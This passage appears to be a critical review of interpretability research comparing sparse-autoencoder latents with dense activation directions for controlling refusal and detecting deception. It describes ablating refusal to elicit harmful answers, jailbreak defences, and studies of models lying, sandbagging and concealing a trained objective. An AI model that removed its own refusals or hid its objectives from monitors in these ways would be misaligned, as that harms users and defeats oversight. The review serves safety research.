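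The dense method hardly worked on Llama. It got harmful answers to only 5.7% of requests, even with a change more than twice as large as the SAE's largest. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama represents refusal, but the way they computed the direction may be another reason. They contrasted harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, while Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported that removing a dense direction ended 69.5% of refusals in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, so a better dense baseline for Llama probably exists.

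The Gemma-2-27B comparison does not match the dense and SAE interventions on how much they change the activations. The smallest dense setting tested changed them by 60%, compared with 28% for the SAE, and made some of the model's text incoherent. A smaller dense setting might have done better. The researchers also ran the model in a compressed form that solved only 12% of GSM8K problems before any intervention, which left little room to measure damage.

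The control with random latents has a similar weakness. On Gemma-2-27B, ablating as many random latents as refusal latents left the model's behaviour almost unchanged, but it altered the activations by only 2%. The number of latents alone therefore does not explain the effect, but this control doesn't show what a random change of 28% would have done.

### Incoherent answers and disagreeing judges

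Luo and colleagues checked every answer for coherence, because an automated judge can misgrade incoherent text. The check looks at the answer's length, the variety of its words, the share of its characters that are letters, and any repeated phrases.

The coherence check mattered most for the largest ablations. On Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of answers were coherent after the largest ablation. A person read 30 answers that the judge had labeled unsafe but that had failed the coherence check, and found all 30 degenerate. Of 30 answers that passed the check after a smaller ablation, 25 complied with the harmful request.

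On Gemma-2-2B the check was not enough, because the ranking of one SAE ablation against dense steering depended on the judge. After that ablation, the main judge, Llama Guard, labelled 47.7% of all answers both unsafe and coherent. A second judge, from the HarmBench test suite, assesses whether an answer carries out the request, and its rate for the same outputs was 0.8%. The two judges largely agreed about dense steering of the same model, at 42.3% and 36.3% respectively.

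The judges probably disagree because steering with the SAE damaged the small model. At matched sizes, it left Gemma-2-2B 44 to 50 percentage points worse on GSM8K than dense steering did, and text from a model in that state can read as unsafe without giving the user anything useful. The prompts do not explain the disagreement, because the judges gave similar rates for the SAE on Llama with prompts from the same source. Many SAE studies use Gemma-2-2B, including several on sparsity and width, so a refusal result on it that relies on a single judge deserves particular caution.

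On Gemma-2-9B, the two judges also diverged as the ablation grew, though far less. According to the second judge, larger ablations barely increased harmful answers, while dense steering at the same layer raised them from 16% to 38%. The reversal therefore holds under either judge.

### No single switch

Luo and colleagues also ablated the top refusal latents of Gemma-2-9B one at a time. Ablating the most effective latent raised the rate of harmful answers to at most 4%, and the average effect was below 0.2 percentage points. Refusal weakened noticeably only when they ablated a large group together. This could mean that the dictionary split refusal among many latents, as dictionary B does, or that the model itself has redundant ways to refuse.

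The group was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the selection with three different samples of prompts, 84% of the latents in each group appeared in all three. This is evidence that the choice of prompts matters little for this SAE. They did not repeat the selection with a second SAE, so the test doesn't show whether another SAE would divide refusal in the same way.

### The cost of strengthening refusal

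For most developers, it is more useful to make a model refuse more harmful requests than fewer. Luo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B with harmful requests that it answered about 91% of the time. Amplifying refusal latents suppressed harmful answers more than adding a dense direction of the same size, but damaged reasoning badly. Reducing harmful answers to 30% lowered scores by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU with the dense method, compared with 19 and 6 with the SAE method.

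They conclude that sparse latents remove refusal more precisely than dense directions do, and that dense directions are better for adding it. The claim about adding refusal is well supported on this model. The claim about removing it relies on comparisons with all-layer steering and conflicts with their own same-layer results.

An earlier study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), found a similar drawback. The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Fewer than 100 latents were active while the model refused one dangerous request, and the researchers tried turning up each one. They then held the most effective latent at a fixed high strength for every input.

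| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| latent held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| latent held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised ones. The latent clearly increased refusal, and the effect generalised well beyond the single request used to find the latent. But at the higher strength, the model refused two-thirds of safe prompts and got less than half as many maths problems right. Refusals do not explain the lower scores, because the model never refused a benchmark question.

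Attacks that lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns succeeded 56% of the time on average. The system prompt cut this to 29%, and the latent at its higher strength cut it to 33%. The prompt caused more needless refusals than the latent on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only the latent seriously damaged general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features behind refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. Their experiment cannot rule out a fault in the SAE instead, because they compared the latent with prompting and with a method that redirects the model's attention, but not with a dense refusal direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that many SAEs mix concepts. Amplifying a latent from such an SAE would disturb unrelated abilities even if the model keeps them separate from refusal. On Gemma-2-9B, the dense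 direction strengthened refusal with little loss of general ability, which suggests that the SAE or the choice of latents is part of the problem.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the same question open in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models and steered two of the models with one refusal latent each. With steering, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 95.0% of unsafe XSTest prompts, up from 68.5%, but it also refused 51.6% of safe ones, up from 3.2%. Both increases were smaller in the smaller model. The SAEs were trained on educational web pages, which presumably contain few refusals, so the study adds to the evidence that an SAE trained on web text can still contain a vector that induces refusal.

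When He and colleagues steered with a random latent as a control, refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell to 2.3%. They interpret this as evidence that the choice of latent is critical, but it may also mean that the model had stopped working properly. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which incoherent text would seldom contain. Refusals also fell to nearly zero when they steered too strongly with the refusal latent itself. The study reports neither a coherence check nor a test of general ability under steering. They had already computed a dense refusal direction to choose the layer, so they could easily have steered with it too, for comparison.

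### A jailbreak defence that uses many latents

The best evidence for sparse latents comes from Assogba and colleagues, whose defence shifts a group of latents back towards the strengths they have when a harmful request has no jailbreak. They point out that earlier studies with poor results steered only a handful of latents, often chosen by their descriptions. Their dense baseline adds the average difference between activations on plain and jailbroken requests. It acts at the same layer as the SAE, so it avoids the main fault in the all-layer comparisons.

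They matched the methods by damage. For each method they took the safest setting that lowered none of three scores by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores cover MMLU, the following of instructions, and fluency. The table gives safety out of 100 on a mixture of 12 jailbreaks:

| Model | No defence | Reminder in the prompt | Dense vector | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
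| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

The SAE method beat the dense vector on all four models, though by only 0.4 points on Gemma-2-9B. The gap was larger against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. With a looser limit of 0.25 on each loss, safety under PAIR was 67 for the SAE method and 18 for the dense vector on Llama, and 34 and 22 on Gemma-2-9B.

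On Llama, a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly gave higher safety than the SAE method in the table, with no measurable loss of ability. On Qwen, a fine-tuning method called latent adversarial training reached 79.5 with less damage than the SAE method, but used about twice as much training data.

Steering with the latents also turns out to be a dense intervention. The defence adds a fixed amount $\Delta_i$ to each latent $i$ in the chosen set $S$ and keeps the reconstruction error. Since the decoder simply adds up its vectors, the whole operation is the same as adding one constant vector:

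$$x' = x + v, \qquad v = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Assogba and colleagues confirmed that the two versions agree almost exactly, and the single-vector version doesn't require running the SAE. The advantage therefore comes from the better vector that the dictionary helped them find, not from acting on the model sparsely.

Their tests of the selection method support this. They normally compare how strongly a latent activates on the same words with and without the jailbreak, and keep only latents that shift consistently. When they dropped both steps and chose latents by the size of the average shift, safety rose but the model became nearly useless. Comparing the same words did not help the dense method, which suggests that the dictionary makes it possible to discard irrelevant parts of the difference. The SAE method also has more chances to find a good result, because it searches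 over both the number of latents and the strength of the intervention, while the dense method has only one setting.

These findings seem to conflict with the large loss of capability from amplifying latents on Gemma-2-9B. However, the two studies chose latents differently, one by similarity to a refusal direction and the other by their response to jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues also tuned the strength of their intervention to limit the damage, and they did not test maths. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GSM8K scores fell about three times as far as MMLU scores at the same level of safety, so a defence that preserves MMLU scores could still harm reasoning.

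They also ran the defence with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of differing sparsity, using the same layer within each model. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error reliably predicted the trade-off between safety and usefulness. If low L0 mixes features within latents as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, one might expect the sparsest SAEs to do worst, unless shifting a whole group of latents hides the problem.

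A researcher can learn little about how jailbreaks work from the chosen latents. On Llama, the top-ranked latent responds to text about freedom of speech, which could be relevant, but the descriptions of others mention musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. All of the top 25 became weaker under a jailbreak, and only six were ever active in one. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing what the plain request would have activated, but they say it remains difficult to explain behaviour through individual latents.

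### Dictionaries with random directions

A large group of latents may control a behaviour only because a large dictionary contains enough vectors to build almost any direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on real activations by training SAEs in which some parts stay random. The main comparison uses Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, or 32 per activation dimension.

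In the causal test, the experimenter tries to change one fact in the model's output without changing another. For example, the experimenter copies the strengths of some latents from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The latents to copy are chosen in a separate training step. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 on this test, and SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.73. SAEs whose decoder vectors were frozen at those starting points scored 0.57 to 0.62.

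The match between the first two scores is less damning than it sounds. "Close" here means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting vector, so a decoder vector can take the form

$$d = 0.8\, r_0 + 0.6\, u$$

where $r_0$ is the random start and $u$ is a perpendicular direction of the training's choice. A cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction is a great deal in 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These dictionaries have learned something. The completely fixed decoders are the stricter control, and they did clearly worse, although still well enough to show that a respectable editing score requires no learned directions.

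*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and it does not test refusal. But the same concern applies to the subspaces in the Gemma-2-9B comparison. The span of the chosen latents' decoder vectors contained 68%, 75% and 84% of the length of the refusal direction as the group grew. These percentages are little evidence that the dictionary had learned much about refusal, because random vectors would do about as well. If all 16,384 decoder vectors pointed in random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional activation space, and a researcher picked the same numbers of them by their cosine with the refusal direction, their span would contain roughly 64%, 75% and 85% of its length. The picked vectors would have an average cosine with the refusal direction of only 0.03 to 0.04, but there would be hundreds of them, enough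 for their combined span to contain most of its length.

Luo and colleagues used these percentages only to check that their dense baseline was workable, so the calculation does not undermine their results. But it means that a group of latents can span most of the refusal direction without any of them representing refusal. Their random control, which draws other latents from the trained SAE, does not address this. A better control would be to train an SAE with a fixed random decoder, pick the vectors nearest the refusal direction by the same rule, and see whether ablating those latents weakens refusal as much.

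### The model's own neurons

Neurons offer a set of directions that needs no dictionary at all. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with $w_i$ in place of $d_i$. The difference is that the language model's own training sets these vectors, so there is no second seed, width or sparsity penalty to change them.

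In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace which parts of a model produce a given output. This finding contradicts the usual argument against neurons, which is that a concept involves too many of them, while an SAE needs only a few latents.

Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks as part of an Anthropic fellowship. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the words their output vectors promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had ranked similarly in Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent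 experiment. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods.

If this result extends to refusal, it weakens the case for training an SAE just to get a steering vector. The result would still depend on the experimenter's choice of neurons. Descriptions of when a neuron is active can also mislead. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of one of the Gospels. An automated summary of what activates the neuron omits the name. Researchers looking for refusal neurons, like those looking for refusal latents, therefore have to examine what each one does to the output.

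### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results and reply that SAEs were never mainly meant for control. Unlike a dense direction, an SAE can be trained without examples of a concept chosen in advance, so it might reveal something nobody had thought to test.

Anthropic uses SAEs in this way. A post on its Transformer Circuits Thread describes latents that reveal general tendencies in a model, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can turn such a latent into a probe to monitor other conversations, or use it to trace the causes of a particular response. According to the post, this is difficult in practice because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations to examine, and many of them concern syntax or word choice and are irrelevant to safety.

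This reply fits the evidence from the jailbreak defence, where the dictionary helped find a vector but wasn't needed to apply it. It also makes a positive finding less dependent on the SAE, because once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can collect examples of it, compute a dense direction and test its effect without the dictionary. If the effect holds, it doesn't matter whether an SAE trained with another seed would have produced the same latent.

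But auditors can also find hidden behaviours without SAEs. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart before fine-tuning helped an auditor do this. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous tendency also depends on which SAE was used in the search, because that SAE may have split the concept, absorbed it or never learned it.

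## How well findings about deception features survive a change of dictionary

Nobody seems to have repeated a causal finding about deception latents on a second dictionary, and most of the findings come from a single dictionary. Deception is also harder to measure than refusal, which is usually easy to see in the model's reply. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake, a line in a story or an answer the user asked for, and the words can be identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what the model represents as true and why it wrote something else.

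### Different behaviours called deception

Researchers usually define deception in a way they can score, and their definitions differ. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) counts a model as deceptive when it gives a false answer to a prompt that requests one. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) counts a model as deceptive when it keeps a secret it has been told to keep. In both cases the model is following instructions, which is far from the deception that worries safety researchers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found more evidence for strategic deception than for any other property it assessed, but rated it only "weakly plausible". It also warned that most studies prompted or strongly guided the model to deceive.

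These behaviours may not share a cause. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) computed dense directions from deception the model was told to carry out and from deception it produced without being told to. The experimenters subtracted each direction while the model answered prompts that elicit spontaneous deception, and a judge scored how much it fabricated. At a strength of 0.5, every direction lowered the score from 6.2 without steering to between 1.0 and 2.3, while six random directions left it between 4.5 and 7.0. At a strength of 1.5, a direction taken from instructed prompts still lowered the score, to 3.7, but one taken from spontaneous replies raised it to 35.8. Using dense directions instead of a dictionary therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the result can reverse depending on the direction's source and strength.

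Another difficulty is that researchers usually find deception latents by searching automatic labels, which describe the text on which each latent is active. A latent labelled "deception" may respond reliably to novels about liars, news about fraud, role-play or the word "secret", yet stay inactive when the model itself lies.

### Deception latents and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used an SAE from Goodfire to steer latents with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" in Meta's open chat model Llama 3.3 70B. While steering, they told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious and requested an honest answer. In the main test, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these latents together, with 50 trials in each direction. The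 model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the latents suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

If the model were role-playing when it claims experience, amplifying these latents should produce more such claims. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience. They also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered truthfully 44% of the time with the latents suppressed and 20% with them amplified.

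In control runs with three other opening prompts, including one about consciousness as a concept, the model never claimed experience under either setting. Steering had little effect on how violent, sexual or otherwise objectionable its text was, although amplification raised the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale. These results make it less likely that suppression simply switched off the model's safety training.

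Berg and colleagues' TruthfulQA comparison lacks a control in which unrelated latents are steered equally hard. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that turning up a latent for talking like a pirate made the model's account of the Andromeda galaxy less accurate, and that many of its facts were wrong at a strength of 1. Berg and colleagues stayed at or below 0.6, but they often steered several latents at once, so some of the fall on TruthfulQA could be general damage from steering. The reported scores also compare suppression with amplification, so they don't show how far either one moved the model from its normal accuracy.

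The latents' subject matter could also explain part of the main result. One latent's label mentions concealing an artificial nature. When the latents were amplified, one reply read "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". A latent that promotes talk of machines and pretence could produce such a denial whether or not the model represents the denial as false.

The model may instead be imitating human descriptions of experience from its training data without representing this as a performance. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) considers it the likely one. Such imitation would explain why claims of experience don't depend on deception latents, but not why amplifying those latents removes the claims. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may change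 what the model represents as true as well as what it says. In that case, suppressing the latents would not uncover a more honest answer.

The experiment is good evidence that these latents affect how Llama answers the question, but much weaker evidence that they control honesty. It also used only one dictionary.

### The same dictionary in a lying game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used Goodfire's dictionary for the same model. They wrote a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and will probably lose if it admits this. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In a version with snails and slugs, they steered more than 100 of Llama's latents whose labels related to deception. Llama still claimed to be a snail when it was leading the slugs, even with the latents turned down as far as the tool allowed. Suppressing a banana latent did stop the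 model mentioning bananas, so the method could work for an ordinary topic.

One of the latents they steered was labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label that also appears in the experiment on claims of experience. Steering under that label changed what the model said about consciousness but did not stop it from lying about its faction. The two results are compatible, because an answer about consciousness and a lie told to win a game may have different causes. Berg and colleagues also steered several latents together in their main test, and lying may persist when single latents are changed for the same reason that refusal persists when only B1 or B2 is removed. Still, the difference shows that the label "deception" predicts little about the effects of steering, even when the dictionary stays the same.

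Deception is also hard to define in this game, because the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. A false claim about its faction is therefore partly obedience and partly role-play. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played only a few times.

The second dictionary, Gemma Scope, provides evidence only about detection, and the causal result comes only from Llama. In Gemma Scope, a latent for secrecy was reliably active during the lies, while latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Results from both dictionaries therefore suggest that latent labels are a poor guide to lying.

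In a separate test, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Without using labels, they found that latent activations separated cases where it traded from those where it refused, in Goodfire dictionaries for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the smaller dictionary, the latents that best separated the two concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These latents would help detect trading, but an insider trade is not in itself a lie, and they did not test whether the latents influenced the decision.

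### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities. An informal study posted on an online forum tried to undo it by steering 15 latents from Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. One was labeled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which is nearly a definition of sandbagging.

The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama answered 58.6% correctly with a normal system prompt and 15.6% when its prompt told it to underperform. The researchers measured how much of the lost accuracy $A$ each latent restored:

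$$R = \frac{A_{\text{steered}} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

Steering some latents related to sandbagging or to being evaluated restored about as much performance as steering latents for expertise and truthfulness, and more than steering unrelated ones. But amplifying a latent for Japanese emoticons also helped, for no obvious reason. Telling the model in one sentence that it was already deployed and not under evaluation also worked, without any steering.

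This measure rewards noise. The questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy, which is better than the sandbagging model's 15.6%. An intervention that only confused the model into guessing would score

$$R = \frac{25 - 15.6}{43} \approx 0.22$$

The measure also leaves out refusals and gibberish, so broken replies don't count against a latent. A commenter asked for a comparison with a random vector of equal size, which would show how much of the recovery comes from disruption. The model was told to underperform, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a model did so without being told. The researchers did not repeat the test on a second dictionary.

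### Concealment and confession

Another forum study compared replies that conceal an objective with replies that confess it. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B, released by Anthropic, that was trained to exploit biases in the models that score its answers and to hide that it does so. The author ran 3,573 pairs of ready-made replies, one of each kind, through this model, averaged the activations over each reply, and looked for differences in Goodfire's dictionary. Forty-three latents were more active on concealing replies after a correction for 65,536 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. One of the five published examples has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, above this cut-off, so the count may be slightly too high.

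This finding is about detection, since the author did not steer or ablate the latents, and the model was reading the replies, not deciding whether to conceal anything. The latents may respond only to differences in wording. Latent 53054 was often active on replies that praised the question and then changed the subject, and latent 6725 was active on stock phrases about being an AI language model.

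A comparison with ordinary Llama, which did not have the deceptive training, supports this reading for some of them. For latent 53054, the difference between concealing and confessing replies was 0.040 in the deceptive model and 0.020 in ordinary Llama. For latent 57634, which recurred across runs but did not pass the correction, the difference was larger in ordinary Llama than in the deceptive model. Latent 33404 showed almost no difference in ordinary Llama, so it is a better candidate for something the training added.

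A follow-up by the same author tracked four latents through three stages of training. It reports that latents such as 53054 showed near-zero differences between the replies in the first two stages and began to separate them only in the last, when the model learned to resist interrogation. That fits poorly with the earlier figure of 0.020 for ordinary Llama. Either training removed the difference and then restored it, or the measurement is noisy. Both studies used one dictionary. Only an intervention could show whether any of these latents helps the model conceal its objective.

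### Secrets and transcoders

Lim and colleagues did intervene, using transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder also has sparse latents, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. They used a published set of transcoders for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and gave the model 100 prompts containing a secret word that it had to keep hidden. A user then asked for the word. They counted the model as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

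They traced connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and kept 112 latents that could flip the model's answer when steered. For the main test they took the ten that occurred most often. If $f$ is a latent's normal activation, the two interventions set it to

$$f - 5f = -4f \qquad \text{or} \qquad f + 5f = 6f$$

Pushing the ten latents down to $-4f$ made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. Pushing them up to $6f$ made it keep the secret in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed the word. It also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. Lim and colleagues tried no other strengths, so the model may have revealed the word in those cases because the push was too strong.

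The controls were groups of ten drawn at random from the other deception latents. The chosen ten had a larger effect than these groups, which shows that they have more influence than the rest of the list. Unrelated latents might still have worked too, since a push to $-4f$ might well disrupt how a model processes its instructions, whatever the latents represent. The researchers also chose latents for their ability to flip answers and then tested them on similar prompts, which favours a positive result.

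Reversing two latents, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, made Qwen reveal the secret word every time. Reversing 28 other pairs from the top ten did so 45.8% of the time on average. The two latents seem to affect whether Qwen follows an instruction to keep a secret, but the results for the other pairs suggest that other latents do too. Lim and colleagues say they could not repeat the experiment with another set of transcoders.

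| Study | Dictionary | Intervention | Main control | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | steering two to four latents together | other prompts and subjects | none |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | steering over 100 labelled latents | a banana latent | detection only |
| Forum study of sandbagging | Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | steering 15 latents | unrelated latents | none |
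| Forum studies of concealment | Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | none | ordinary Llama, other replies | none |
| Lim and colleagues | transcoders, Qwen3-4B | multiplying ten latents | other deception latents | none |

Four of the five rows depend on one dictionary for one model, so any agreement between them could come from that dictionary. Goodfire trained it on chat logs and removed about 3.5% of its latents, including dead ones, before release. In February 2026 the company withdrew the interface that several of these studies used. The dictionary's weights have been available to download, but DeLeeuw and colleagues' copy came without labels, so the label searches are harder to repeat exactly.

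### Testing what a label predicts

In 2024, work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders cannot repeat that work because they have no access to the model's activations. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, so both the model and the dictionary changed.

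The basic result held. A latent for coffee was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other latents were less dependable. One labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. Two more latents in other layers had the same label but different activation patterns and effects. Turning up a tennis latent a little changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and doubling the strength changed it to tennis.

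Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and did not test deception, so their study can't show how often such failures occur. But if latents with the same label can differ in this way for coffee, a researcher can't assume that two latents labelled "deception" in different dictionaries are the same.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, offer a more systematic test, which they applied to latents for reasoning. They argue that sparsity favours latents for a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", over latents for a behaviour that takes many forms. Suppose a cue has strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the behaviour has a total length of about 1, but it is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. With perpendicular decoder vectors, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.6$ lowers every strength by 0.3 and sets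 anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7. For the rest, their theorem bounds the share of squared length that survives on average:

$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{100}}{2} = 3$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and the bound is about 0.3%. The numbers are invented, but lies probably vary at least as much as reasoning does. An SAE might therefore learn a latent for a reassuring phrase but none for lying.

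To test real latents, they took the 100 that best separated reasoning from other text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most strongly into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining latents they examined, a language model wrote ordinary text that activated the latent and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer activated the latent. None of the latents in 22 configurations met their standard for representing reasoning.

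A researcher could apply the same procedure to deception by inserting words such as "secret" into honest replies, writing honest stories about liars, and rewording lies without changing what is false in them. The standard is strict, since someone who searches hard enough can probably find exceptions for almost any detector. More importantly, inserting a word shows what activates the latent, not what the latent causes the model to do. A latent that responds mainly to wording might still influence a lie, so these tests can't replace steering or ablation.

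In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) object that researchers usually check a label by steering one latent at one strength. They varied the strength, steered latents both alone and together, and compared the results with those of steering along random directions that change the activations by the same amount.

One experiment steered a small Qwen model with a latent whose label was about disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model wrote disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the latent reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. Suppressing a latent in Gemma-2-2B also replaced disclaimers with another voice.

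This matters for claims of experience because Berg and colleagues' argument about role-play depends on the sign of the effect, and amplifying a latent can evidently remove the behaviour that its label describes. They varied the strength for individual latents, which many studies don't do, but they did not compare the results with random directions of matched size.

Steering several latents together can also degrade the text. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled 7 of 72 replies with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched size. Common checks for repetition and length missed badly impoverished text, including cases where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. The short affirmations that Berg and colleagues quote, such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", are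 coherent, but experiments of this kind would benefit from a measure of word variety.

Latents can be good even when their labels are poor. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAE steering performed about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, when the labels came from a different source. The failure to stop lying in the snail game may therefore be stronger evidence against searching by label than against the dictionary. A better search would start from examples of lies and choose latents by their effect on the output.

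### Detecting lies with latents or whole activations

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE latents with dense activations as inputs to lie detectors. They used one layer of Gemma-2-27B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents, and trained the detectors on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table shows how simple linear classifiers scored on four other kinds of lie. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ceiling is the score of a classifier trained on half of the same test set, using the model's activations after a follow-up question.

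| Kind of lie | Dense | SAE | Ceiling, dense | Ceiling, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two inputs perform about equally, mostly because both fail. The ceilings show that the SAE preserves nearly all the information a classifier could use, so the difficulty is in generalizing from one kind of lie to another. On the last row, the classifiers do worse than guessing and tend to rate honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Dense classifiers on a Mistral model did even worse there, at 0.13 to 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to direct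 fabrications. They also mention the simpler possibility that the training examples were too different from the test examples.

The study used one dictionary and did not intervene on the model. Its results make a general "deception latent" less likely, since even a classifier that can combine every latent didn't find a signal common to these lies. They don't rule out a latent that causes one kind of lie.

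### Repeating a claim on two dictionaries

Researchers could already test a deception finding on two dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Scope was trained on the base model, and a Goodfire SAE was trained on the chat version. They would first need a lie that this smaller model tells reliably without being told to. They could then select latents in each dictionary by their effect on lying in half of the examples, and test whether steering those latents stops the lies in the other half. Because causal roles differ between SAE families even for single words, the researchers should say in advance how similar the two effects need to be.

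Experimenters would also have to match the size of the interventions. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same steering coefficient is not comparable between Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, because the two treat the length of decoder vectors differently. A latent could seem to lose its causal role in a new dictionary only because the intervention was smaller. If experimenters matched the interventions, used unrelated latents as controls and checked that the model could still answer ordinary questions, a failure to stop the lies in one dictionary would be informative. If interventions in both dictionaries stopped the same lies, that would be the first good evidence that a deception finding describes the model and not just one SAE.
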